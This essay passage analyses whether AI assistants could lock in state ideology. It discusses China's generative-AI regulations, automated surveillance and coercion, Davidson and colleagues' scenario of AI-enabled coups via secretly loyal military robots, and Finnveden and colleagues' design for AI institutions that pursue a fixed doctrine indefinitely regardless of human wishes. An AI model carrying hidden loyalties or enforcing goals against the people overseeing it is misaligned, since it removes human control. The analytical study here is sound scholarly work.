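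Evidence about whether a doctrine persists after its regime falls probably errs in the opposite direction from evidence about whether it persists while the regime rules. People questioned after the fall had stopped hearing the doctrine, and schools and newspapers were telling them it was wrong, so their answers understate how long it would have lasted with official support. People questioned under a surviving regime are still hearing the doctrine and may be afraid to disagree, so their answers overstate how much they believe it. Studies conducted after a fall also cover only regimes that fell, and more firmly held doctrines may belong to regimes that are still standing.

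### What an assistant would have to beat

"More durable than past propaganda" can mean several things, and the historical record sets a different bar for each.

| What lasted | The record | What would beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme belief from schooling | A gap of about six percentage points, five to six decades after Nazi schooling ended | A larger gap, as long after people stop using the assistant |
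| A general political outlook | East–West gap still open after 27 years; estimate of one to two generations to close | A gap that takes longer than two generations to close |
| The effect of a broadcast medium on votes | Gone within a month of a change of control | An effect that survives retraining the assistant to say the opposite |
| Rule by one party | 74 years in the Soviet Union, 78 so far in North Korea | Longer rule than the same party would have had with older media alone |

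Assistants have been in wide use for only about four years, so nobody can yet measure them against the first two rows, and the last row requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The third could be tested soon by giving people a slanted assistant for some weeks, switching it to the opposite slant, and measuring how much of the first effect remained a month later. Adena and colleagues' result suggests that very little would remain in the case of radio.

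Assistants could remove some of the obstacles that past propagandists faced. Nazi radio repelled some listeners because it broadcast the same message to everyone. An assistant could avoid this by giving an anti-Semite and a tolerant person different reasons for supporting the same government. But users who compare their answers may notice that the doctrine changes from person to person.

A government with access to users' questions would also know more than the Shah did. In Kuran's account, people who hide their opposition keep the rulers as ignorant of it as everyone else. If a hundred thousand people in one city asked their assistants within a week why bread had become so expensive, the government could lower the price before anyone protested. It would lose this advantage if people suspected it was reading their questions, because they would be as careful with the assistant as they are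 with a stranger.

People's thresholds for joining a protest also depend on what they expect others to do, and an assistant could tell each user that nearly everyone else is content. That might delay the first protests, but the claim would be hard to maintain once users could see crowds protesting.

An assistant could prolong a doctrine that hardly anybody believes, without persuading anyone. Praising the party probably troubles the student with the history essay less when a machine has written the words. In Kuran's terms, she sacrifices less integrity. If honesty counts for 0.4 in the earlier formula instead of 0.8, a convinced opponent waits until 30% of people have come out against the government instead of 10%. But the same change would lower the loyalist's threshold from 90% to 70%, because being honest about his support would matter less to him too. A revolt would be harder to start,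 but once it was under way, the government's last supporters would desert it sooner.

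## The view that control over models is what lasts, not a fixed doctrine

Governments change their doctrines, sometimes within weeks, but both those who expect assistants to entrench an official doctrine and those who expect its effects to fade tend to treat the doctrine as fixed. A regime would have little use for a model that always kept to the official line from the year it was trained. It would want models whose answers it can rewrite, and its power to rewrite them might become permanent.

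### Two reversals in China

For nearly three years, China tried to stop every outbreak of COVID-19 with mass testing and lockdowns. Xi Jinping defended this "zero-COVID" policy at the party congress in October 2022. Protests broke out in several cities in late November, and on 7 December the government gave up most mass testing and let people with mild infections isolate at home. State media had spent years describing the harm the virus was doing in countries that lived with it. About a week after the change, Zhong Nanshan, China's best-known respiratory doctor, suggested calling Omicron infections a "coronavirus cold". In February 2023 the party leadership declared a decisive victory, so the official position was that both the old policy and the new one had been right.

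OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week before the reversal. If most people in China had already been using assistants that nobody could alter, those assistants would have kept giving them the government's old arguments against its new policy.

The reversal on births took much longer. From 1980 the government limited most couples to one child, and officials fined families who had more and forced many women into abortions and sterilisations. The government allowed two children from 2016 and three from 2021, and in 2025 it began paying parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. An assistant trained on village slogans about family size from the 1980s would now discourage births that the state subsidises. No ministry would want that, though it might not matter much, since housing and childcare costs probably affect couples more than anything an assistant tells them.

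So a regime needs to be able to edit its doctrine, but it may not do so in time. China ended zero-COVID after street protests, a weak economy and a variant that was spreading despite the controls. It kept its birth limits for years after Chinese demographers urged it to drop them. If assistants made protest less likely, or if people became too cautious to tell them anything, a ruler could have less reason to change the doctrine, despite having every means to do so.

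### From legal duty to sanction

China's rules for assistants contain very little doctrine. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve terms such as harmony and patriotism. They also prohibit content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image, but they don't mention specific policies such as lockdowns or limits on family size. What counts as harming the nation's image depends on the leadership's current views, so the same clause could require an assistant to defend lockdowns one month and their end the next.

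The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) details the assessment. This national standard took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 kinds of risk, eight of which are violations of the core socialist values. The provider must assemble at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 on each of those eight, so at least 400 test political and moral content. At least 90% of the answers sampled must be free of all 31 risks.

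A model can't pass by refusing to talk about politics. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, reports that a model may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions, though the companies most likely write these questions themselves. The limit on refusals gives developers a reason to teach the model approved answers, even where a filter that changes the subject would be easier.

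The standard is formally a recommendation. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly. CEIAS considers it more than advisory because providers need approval to launch. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud business were among the organisations that drafted it.

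After the assessment, companies that offer their own model file it with the national regulator, while those that only build an app on a model someone else has filed register the app with a local office. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, an article for companies on these procedures, warns that many firms wrongly think the model developer's filing covers them too. Apps already on the market have to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so an official who dislikes an answer can identify the company behind the model.

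By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed these procedures, according to CEIAS. The latest count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 services and 955 apps as of 31 October 2026. The number of services has doubled in about a year, and the number of apps has tripled. One company can file several services, so the state is supervising fewer than 1,245 developers.

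Providers who discover illegal content must stop it, correct the model through further training and report it. Inspectors can require them to explain where their training data came from and how they labelled it. Penalties come mainly from existing laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws don't apply, officials can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can ask other agencies to take technical measures, which in practice means blocking the service.

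The authorities do enforce the rules. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, they removed over 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*. The campaign targeted failure to register, weak content filtering and missing labels on AI-generated images, among other violations. The figures don't separate political cases from the rest, so it isn't clear how much of the enforcement concerns ideology.

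### How quickly each layer can change

The standard provides for changes in the official line. Providers must employ enough monitoring staff for the size of their service, and those staff must keep up with national policy. Providers must also update their list of at least 10,000 keywords at least weekly and their test questions at least monthly. If these rules had existed in December 2022, a company doing only the minimum would have revised its keywords by 14 December and its test questions by early January.

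The times below are rough estimates of the technical work alone.

| Layer | Time to change | What the change tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | minutes to hours | questions in unexpected words |
| Hidden instructions | under an hour | copies of the model that other people run |
| Post-training | days to weeks | questions unlike the new training examples |
| Pretraining | months | old text that comes back with the next collection |

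On the day of a reversal, a developer could add an instruction to describe the new policy as a response to a milder virus and not to call the old one a mistake. That would handle the obvious questions, but someone who asked for help with an essay on public health might still get the old arguments, because the model learned them from three years of newspapers. Over the following weeks, the developer could write several thousand new examples and train the model to prefer them. This works better, but its effects are hard to confine to the intended topic. CEIAS found that several Chinese models repeated Beijing's positions even when asked about the politics of other countries.

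Changing the pretraining takes longest. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model, released in late 2024, took 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, or about 54 days, not counting the time to collect and clean the text. China's national standard excludes any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. An earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also excluded information that the government blocks. Neither rule would remove old editorials in favour of zero-COVID, which were legal when they appeared, unless the government went back and banned what its own newspapers had published.

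Filing can add to these times. Mondaq's article explains that writing new prompts or connecting a model to a new database usually doesn't change its filing status, but substantially retraining someone else's model may require a separate filing, and no rule specifies how much retraining counts as substantial. Filing in Beijing takes two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A government in a hurry could presumably waive the filing requirement.

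### Copies that nobody can recall

The state can't edit copies of a model that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. A downloaded copy doesn't include the company's filters and hidden instructions, but it keeps whatever post-training put into the weights. A study that CEIAS cites found censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model even when people ran it on their own computers. Such a copy would keep giving the answers approved in early 2025 even if the party later changed its mind about them.

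The standard includes rules meant to prevent this on phones. When a model runs on the device itself, the provider must update its keyword list whenever the phone is online and repeatedly remind people who haven't installed a major update. These rules can't affect a hobbyist in Brazil, or one in Chengdu who keeps the computer offline. Officials can still act against a company that offers an old copy to the public in China, since the company would usually have to file that copy first.

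The state that put the doctrine into a model cannot change it in a copy someone else owns, but the owner can retrain that copy. Old copies also serve as a historical record. A historian could question a model from 2025 to learn what the party wanted people to hear that year, and compare its answers with those of a newer model.

### Which kind of permanence is worse

A reformer can use central control to change what assistants say, which is its one clear advantage over fixed content. In 1988, after Mikhail Gorbachev had allowed more open discussion of the Soviet past, the authorities cancelled school history exams because the textbooks no longer matched what people could read in the newspapers. New textbooks took years, far longer than retraining assistants would.

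A less scrupulous leader could use the same power to hide that the official line had changed. Newspapers from 2021 remain in libraries and homes, so readers can compare editions. An assistant answers each person in private, in slightly different words every time, and the company can replace the model overnight. People would still remember their own lockdowns, but they would find it harder to prove what the government had told them about distant events. Saved answers would help if enough people saved them before knowing which ones would matter.

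Control over models also keeps out rivals. An opposition group with a printing press could once reach at least a few thousand readers. Today such a group can run an assistant privately from downloaded weights, but in China it needs approval from the government it opposes to offer the assistant to the public.

Fixed content would be worse than central control in one respect, because it would bind the rulers too. If a founder who distrusted his successors made assistants permanently teach that families should have one child, a later leader who saw the population shrinking could not change that teaching. But developers can retrain today's assistants, so where a government supervises the developers, content stays fixed only as long as the government wants it to. Central control is the more pressing danger because it already exists in China, even though it leaves more room for change.

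### Whether this is value lock-in

A reasonable objection is that no values have been locked in if the content keeps changing. A party that punished couples for having a second child and later paid them to have one has not fixed any view about families. The office with the power to decide lasts, but the next person to hold it may decide differently.

One reply is that the Chinese Communist Party changed its policies to preserve its own rule. In 1979 Deng Xiaoping named four principles that nobody was to question: the socialist road, the people's democratic dictatorship, the leadership of the Communist Party, and Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought. In the following decades the party broke up the communes and admitted private entrepreneurs as members. It reinterpreted the socialist road until Deng's predecessors would hardly have recognised it, but it never reinterpreted its own leadership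 in a way that would let someone else take over. If every alternative to party rule is excluded for good, the range of values that those in power could hold might be small enough to meet Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of lock-in.

The reply only works for that one value. A set that allows both Mao's communes and Alibaba is not small, and almost any government wants to stay in power. Citizens who want to choose their rulers would lose as much under permanent control as under a permanent doctrine. But someone who cares about which values shape the distant future should treat the two differently, because a ruler who can edit the doctrine, or that ruler's successor, can still be persuaded to change it.

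Much therefore depends on who the next ruler is. If a new leader takes over every ten years, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to give up control over models, the chance that the control survives ten successions is about 35%, which is entrenchment but far from lock-in. If the party could cut that 10% to 1% by screening candidates using years of their private conversations with assistants, the chance would rise to about 90%. But ambitious officials would soon learn to be careful what they typed, and the Soviet party promoted Gorbachev even though it had screened its leaders for decades.

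## The view that regimes last through automated coercion, not belief

A ruler who only wants to stay in power may not need to control what anyone believes, as long as enough people carry out his orders. On this view, AI would entrench regimes mainly by doing work that people might refuse to do.

Refusals to use force have mattered a great deal. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of armed police and soldiers stood ready, but local officials got no clear order from Berlin and let the march pass. Within weeks the government had lost control of the country. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. A court martial sent him to prison, and the government used other units, which it could not have done if most of the army had refused.

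*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states are tied to human interests mostly because they depend on people. States need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and have often had to offer schooling or political rights in return. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and they can disobey or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government. If AI took over these jobs, citizens would lose that leverage, even if nobody had planned it.

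### From finding dissenters to doing without taxpayers

Finding dissenters used to take a lot of people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informants for a population of 16 million. A language model could read every message in such a country, but it would make mistakes. Suppose one adult in 10,000 is organising a protest in a country of 100 million adults, and a model classifies 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else correctly. It would flag 9,900 organisers and about a million people who were not organising anything. Arresting them all would create many new opponents, and checking them by hand, at twenty hours each, would occupy about 10,000 officers for a year. AI could do much of the checking too, but some cases would stay ambiguous after any amount of checking.

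Once police know who the organisers are, they can stop a protest before it starts. In the earlier example of the ten neighbours, police could hold the third neighbour at the station on the morning of the protest. The fourth, who needs to see three people in the street, would then stay at home, and so would the rest, even though the government had not changed anyone's mind. Authorities in Russia and Morocco already use short preventive detentions to disrupt opposition events, according to Guriev and Treisman's *Informational Autocrats* (2019). AI might help them guess whose detention would prevent a protest.

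Replacing the police and soldiers themselves would be a much bigger change. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power using AI more broadly capable than people. A head of government or a general could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into military robots, which would pass the army's security tests and later turn on the government. A few insiders could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking.

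Their paper is mostly about taking power, including in democracies, but a dictator could also use loyal machines to keep power. They recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. In a dictatorship, the person those rules are meant to restrain would have to adopt them.

A dictator who relied on loyal machines would also have to trust whoever built and maintained them, and he might be no better than a democracy at detecting that they were secretly loyal to someone else. Dictators who lose power by force usually lose it to insiders, and until now a coup has needed the cooperation of many officers. If the whole army obeyed one set of credentials, an aide who stole them might not need anyone's help. Automation could therefore make palace coups easier even as it made revolts harder, and the country might stay a dictatorship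 for a very long time while one usurper replaced another.

Finally, rulers need money from the population. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which depends less on its citizens because it has income from sources such as oil. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs and subsidies. Rulers who don't need tax revenue may still think it worth spending money to keep citizens from opposing them.

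Income of this kind doesn't free a ruler from depending on workers either. Oil paid for the Shah of Iran's army, but by the end of 1978 strikes by oil workers had stopped nearly all the country's exports, and he left the following month. A data centre needs few staff, so a strike there would be easier to break. But most governments would depend on foreign suppliers for the chips, and perhaps for the models as well.

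### Facial recognition and unrest in China

There is evidence on the first two steps, though it concerns an older kind of AI. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They took 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020 from a database built on news reports. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as a threatened boycott. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms.

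Unrest led local security agencies to buy more facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, agencies there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more in the next quarter. Something else, such as a local boom, could have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues also looked only at unrest they could predict from the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city protest too, and thunderstorms have no obvious connection with police budgets. With this method, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

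It is harder to find out whether the technology works, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that favours unrest had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. In their first version of the estimate:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

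Here A is how far a prefecture's past purchases were above the average, in standard deviations. At A = 1 the effect is 0.69, about a quarter less than in an average prefecture. Facial recognition and cameras together reduced the effect by about half or more, while cameras alone made no clear difference. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable influence, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to better-run local governments buying more technology.

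Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small sign of AI replacing staff, although people still analysed what the software found. Spending on repression also helped to pay for better technology. Two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, some of them for commercial customers.

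The reduction in unrest is less certain than the purchases. Only two of the four versions of the estimate, which adjust for different local conditions, are statistically significant at the 5% level. Police could not control the weather, but they chose how much facial recognition to buy, so prefectures with a lot of it may have differed in other ways that affected unrest. The study also did not measure opinion, so it cannot show whether people were more afraid or police had removed the organisers. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

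Their data end in 2020. Two years later, after many more purchases, the protests against zero-COVID still spread from city to city within days. Police later traced some of the protesters. Surveillance made protest more dangerous but didn't prevent it or spare the government from having to respond.

### Autocrats who rely less on violence

The economist Guriev and the political scientist Treisman think many modern autocrats survive mainly by managing information. In their model, the public wants a competent ruler but can't observe competence directly, while a small, well-informed elite can. An incompetent ruler puts out propaganda and censors the elite or buys its silence so that the public doesn't find out and overthrow him. Open violence would give him away, since people would wonder why a capable and popular leader needed it.

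To see whether autocrats had changed in this way, they collected data up to 2015 on leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. They drew on more than 950 sources, including human rights reports and truth commission findings. The last row of the table covers all non-democracies, not just the ones these leaders ruled.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
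| More than ten political killings a year | 62% of leaders who took power in the 1980s | 28% of those who did in the 2000s |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the worst year | 59%, 1970s | 16%, 2000s |
| Accused of torturing dissidents | 96%, 1980s | 74%, 2000s |
| Country has an official ideology | 42% in 1983 | around 20% in the 1990s and 2000s |

Better reporting should have made recent leaders look worse, so the real decline in violence may be larger than the recorded one. Leaders classed as informational autocrats also speak differently from older dictators. Words related to violence made up 1.41% of the words in speeches by seven openly violent dictators, including Stalin and Franco, and 0.51% in speeches by five informational autocrats, including Vladimir Putin and Hugo Chávez. The lower figure is close to that of democratic leaders.

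This decline doesn't show that coercion matters less, because a very effective threat also produces few deaths. Guriev and Treisman describe how Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, advised China's premier after the Tiananmen Square massacre. Lee said that when students occupied schools in Singapore, he had sealed off the area, shut off the water and electricity, and warned their parents about dysentery. The students gave up. Lee was certainly managing his image, but he still ended the occupation through quiet coercion. Guriev and Treisman also note that new surveillance technology helps governments find troublemakers before they act. A government that can detain the organisers of a protest in advance doesn't need to shoot at the marchers.

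Some regimes have also become harsher. Guriev and Treisman thought Turkey might have returned to open dictatorship after the failed coup of 2016, and Putin's Russia has imprisoned many people for criticising its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. China kept its official ideology throughout, and it detained very large numbers of people in Xinjiang after Guriev and Treisman's data end.

Even if they are right that information matters more than force, their evidence weakens the case for worrying about ideology. The rulers they describe want citizens to think the country is well run and care much less about what else citizens believe. An assistant that served such a ruler would exaggerate economic growth and blame shortages on others. People can check these claims against their own wages more easily than they can check a claim about the meaning of history, so a long recession would probably damage belief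 in them more than it would damage belief in an ideology.

### How belief and force affect each other

Cheaper coercion can make propaganda less worthwhile for a ruler. Suppose 500,000 people would join a protest if it were safe, and police spend $1,000 a year watching each of them. Propaganda that won over half of them would save $250 million a year. If AI cut the cost of watching someone to $10, the same propaganda would save only $2.5 million, and the ruler might not bother with it. But AI also makes propaganda cheaper, so many rulers would probably keep using both propaganda and coercion.

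Force can make propaganda more convincing by suppressing rival information. An AI assistant's claim that the economy is growing is harder to doubt if the government has blocked foreign newspapers and jailed the economists who publish other estimates. Persuasion also makes force more effective, because police who face fewer opponents can concentrate on the most determined ones.

Violence that people can see may have the opposite effect. Guriev and Treisman cite a study of 46 crackdowns on unarmed protests between 1989 and 2011, each of which killed more than 25 people. In 30% of them, more people mobilised against the government, and in 17% members of the security forces defected. Using machines might nearly eliminate defections, but it would do nothing to prevent mobilisation, and people might be angrier if a machine fired on them.

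Regimes also use ideology to prepare the people who carry out the violence. Guriev and Treisman write that ideology is "often a complement of repression", because it portrays opponents as evil and so motivates police and soldiers to punish them. Machines would not need this motivation, so if they took over most of the violence, a regime would lose one of its main reasons for teaching an ideology.

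### Keeping a worldview or keeping a ruler

North Korea's history suggests that coercion can preserve a ruling family better than it preserves a doctrine. The Kims have held power since the 1940s, but their official ideology has moved from Marxism-Leninism towards their own doctrine of national self-reliance. In 2009 they removed the word "communism" from the constitution.

Coercion can still badly damage a rival worldview. Japan had perhaps 300,000 Christians when its rulers banned the religion throughout the country in 1614. The rulers paid informers and made people tread on holy images to prove they were not believers. When foreign priests were able to return in the 1860s, thousands of villagers around Nagasaki told them that their families had kept the faith in secret, but most descendants of the original Christians no longer believed. A government with AI might leave even fewer believers,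 because families can hide a faith from informers more easily than from the phones and microphones in their own homes.

Automated coercion would close off some of the ways official doctrines have ended. Revolts would be harder to start, and machines would replace the soldiers who might refuse to put them down. Rulers would still age, quarrel with their heirs and lose wars. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an ideology has always needed enough people to sustain it, which limited the harm it could do, and that this limit might disappear if AI spread the ideology instead. A state could then go on enforcing a doctrine that hardly anyone believed. But unless the machines themselves pursued the doctrine, somebody would still decide what they enforced, and whoever inherited that control might not believe the doctrine.

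## The view that the main danger is an ideology in the goals of transformative AI

Nobody would have to inherit that control if AI systems themselves pursued the doctrine. Some researchers think transformative AI, which could do most of the work an economy and a state depend on, could lock in an ideology this way. Suppose a state's doctrine required every teacher to profess the national faith, and an AI system with that doctrine as its goal appointed all teachers. It would keep rejecting unbelievers even if the parents, the other teachers and the minister had all lost their faith.

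Persuasion can't lock in an ideology, because it works through people, who lose interest or change their minds, and whose children have to be taught the ideology from scratch. An ideology in the goals of AI would need people only to put it there.

### Stating a doctrine and pursuing it

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most detailed argument that such a system could last. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) is a later edition of it. In the paper's sense, an AI has a goal if it systematically chooses actions that achieve that goal at least as well as an exceptionally competent and motivated person would. Such an AI may make mistakes, but it never deliberately undermines the institution it serves.

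An assistant can state a doctrine without having it as a goal. It might tell one user that the land belongs to those who work it, as the founders taught, and then help the next user write a contract to buy out a farmer. A system with the doctrine as its goal would look for ways to stop the sale, including ways nobody had suggested, and might never mention the doctrine.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe AI systems that are loyal to one ruler. Such systems would change their doctrine whenever he did, so the doctrine could outlast him only if they were loyal to the doctrine itself.

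### How to build an institution that doesn't change

Finnveden and colleagues argue that it will become feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and have AI pursue it for millions of years. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and that whoever sets this up has plenty of time and money. They say little about how likely anyone is to try.

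The founders first have to record what they want. Writing is a poor way to do this because later readers can't ask the writers about new questions, such as what the Bible's writers would have thought of gene editing. The founders could instead discuss difficult cases with an AI at length, then store the AI as a file. A digital copy of a founder's brain would also work, if anyone learns how to make one. Files can pick up errors, but these can be corrected by comparing several copies. If each copy of a piece of data has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in a hundred million. This assumes that errors occur independently in each copy. A fire in a data centre could destroy several copies at once, so the institution would keep copies on several continents.

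Next, someone has to build AI that competently pursues the stored doctrine. This is the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think the founders would face a relatively easy version of it, because their AI would not need to be more intelligent than people and its values would only need to be close enough to theirs. If the founders already dominated the world, they could also ban cheaper, less trustworthy AI, which would let them use very slow and expensive methods to check their own.

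An AI that governs has to keep learning, and learning might change its goals. To prevent this, the institution could reset its systems often and have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones. For important decisions, it could start up the stored original and ask it what to do. A majority vote among several systems would correct random drift, but not a change that the same new fact caused in all of them, so the institution would have to keep such facts away from them.

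Finally, the institution has to survive threats from outside. Rivals are a bigger threat than natural disasters, since AI doesn't need food and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked out the sun. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which could, in the extreme, assign one AI to watch each person. By their figures, renting chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. That is about $88,000 a year for each person, or $700 trillion for the whole world, around seven times its annual output at the time. But they report that the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Two decades at the slowest rate would bring the worldwide cost below $20 trillion a year. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as nobody could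 build very destructive weapons or a rival power, or escape into space.

Such an institution would not depend on human soldiers and officials, so it could mostly ignore what people thought. Its doctrine would remain law even if people read whatever they liked and mocked it openly.

| Step | What has to be true | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the doctrine | No single event reaches every copy | The doctrine disappears or changes everywhere at once |
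| Building the AI | AI matches people at every task, and someone has solved alignment | The AI pursues something the founders didn't choose |
| Correcting drift | The stored original can judge a world it has never seen | The doctrine changes without anyone deciding to change it |
| Surviving threats | No rival is as strong | A rival can impose its own values |

Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and last steps solid, given their assumptions, and are less sure of the middle two. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have ruled out every source of drift. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth and gives up growth and new technology, because it would face few surprises.

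This also requires rulers who want to bind their successors. But rulers may themselves need to reverse a policy suddenly, as China's leaders did when they dropped zero-COVID. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want an institution that they couldn't later change. Such an institution would appeal more to a dying founder, or to allies who distrusted one another and wanted a machine to enforce their bargain.

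### A doctrine about land

Suppose the doctrine says that the land belongs to those who work it. The founders wrote it when peasants farmed for absentee landlords, and everyone understood what it meant. A century later, robots do all the farm work. The text could now favour the company that owns the robots, the villagers whose grandparents were farmers, or the state.

The institution starts ten fresh copies of the AI that learned from the founders. It tells five about the villagers first and the other five about the company's investment first. If nine of the ten choose the villagers, the villagers get the land. But if the first five choose the villagers and the other five choose the company, the decision depended on the order of the briefing, which Finnveden and colleagues treat as a warning sign.

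They also suggest a check on long-running systems. For example, an AI that has managed farms for decades may have concluded that investing is a kind of work. The institution can give a fresh copy of the AI an accurate summary of this reasoning. If the fresh copy is confident that the reasoning breaks a rule the founders never wanted broken, the older system has drifted.

When the copies can't agree, a cautious institution could choose an option that does no great harm, such as leaving ownership as it is, and keep the question from coming before its judges again. It could also have banned farming robots in the first place. Either approach would keep the institution stable. But if the company already holds the land, leaving ownership as it is means ruling in the company's favor, and nobody knows whether the founders would have wanted that. The institution would therefore preserve its own rulings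 more reliably than the founders' doctrine.

Many doctrines are vague so that people who want different things can all support them. If the founders disagreed about who counts as working the land, an AI that learned from all of them would also learn their disagreement. The AI could ask them to settle thousands of such cases while they were alive, but that might break up their coalition before they had locked anything in.

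Later factions would have less room to reinterpret the doctrine than they have had in churches and communist parties, where each side could quote founders who were no longer alive to correct it. They would compete instead over what to tell the fresh copies about the case. Finnveden and colleagues would let the copies help choose the briefings for further copies. This would make manipulation harder but not impossible, because somebody has to write the first briefing.

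### MacAskill's longer list

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill takes up this argument and adds other ways values might last. He compares restarting the original AI to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. A single country could set up an AI-enforced constitution at home, and that constitution would shape the distant future if the country later dominated the world or kept its share of power. Two rivals could also sign a treaty enforced by the military AI on both sides, provided each could verify the other's systems.

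Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. It isn't clear how much difference longer lives alone would make. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which dictators who didn't age would rule only four years longer on average. But Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China.

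People's beliefs also play a part in MacAskill's account. He expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and thinks parents or governments might one day choose children's preferences too. He therefore thinks a dictator's subjects in that world would probably support the dictator sincerely. Adults might also edit their own minds, for example to make their faith in a party unshakeable.

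MacAskill thinks a regime could start on the path to lock-in before it had any of this technology. It might secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". But doubling the period each time isn't enough to make its power permanent. With a 10% chance of failure at every stage, a regime would have about a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, or more than 10,000 years, and would still fail eventually. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved at each stage, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never failing. So it would have to get better at holding power faster than new threats appeared.

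His overall estimate is that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either good (1) or bad (0), with even odds. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a fall of a third leaves about 0.167. This could mean there is a one in three chance that the outcome is completely settled this century and a two in three chance that the odds stay even. It could also mean that the odds are certain to shift to about 79:21, in one direction or the other. The estimate therefore doesn't imply a one in three chance of lock-in, although it is compatible with one.

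MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. These include who settles space first and whether liberal constitutions last, so the figure is not an estimate for state ideology. The figure is also a personal judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events behind it will happen.

Some people would rather not base policy on such scenarios. In the AlgorithmWatch position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but want attention on accountability instead of AGI and "longtermist abstractions". The two approaches overlap a good deal on state ideology. Letting courts inspect and change the goals of any AI that makes official decisions would help people wrongly refused a benefit today and make it harder to lock in a doctrine later.

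### Whether such an institution would decay

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) argues that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last more or less forever, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that AI will keep its values in a separate part that learning doesn't change.

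Finnveden and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on a separate part, since their institution would correct drift by resetting and testing its systems. The point about software is harder to answer. Old programs often stop working when everything around them changes, and a perfectly preserved judge could become useless in the same way. The institution could prevent that by stopping the world from changing, but that would require power over nearly everything.

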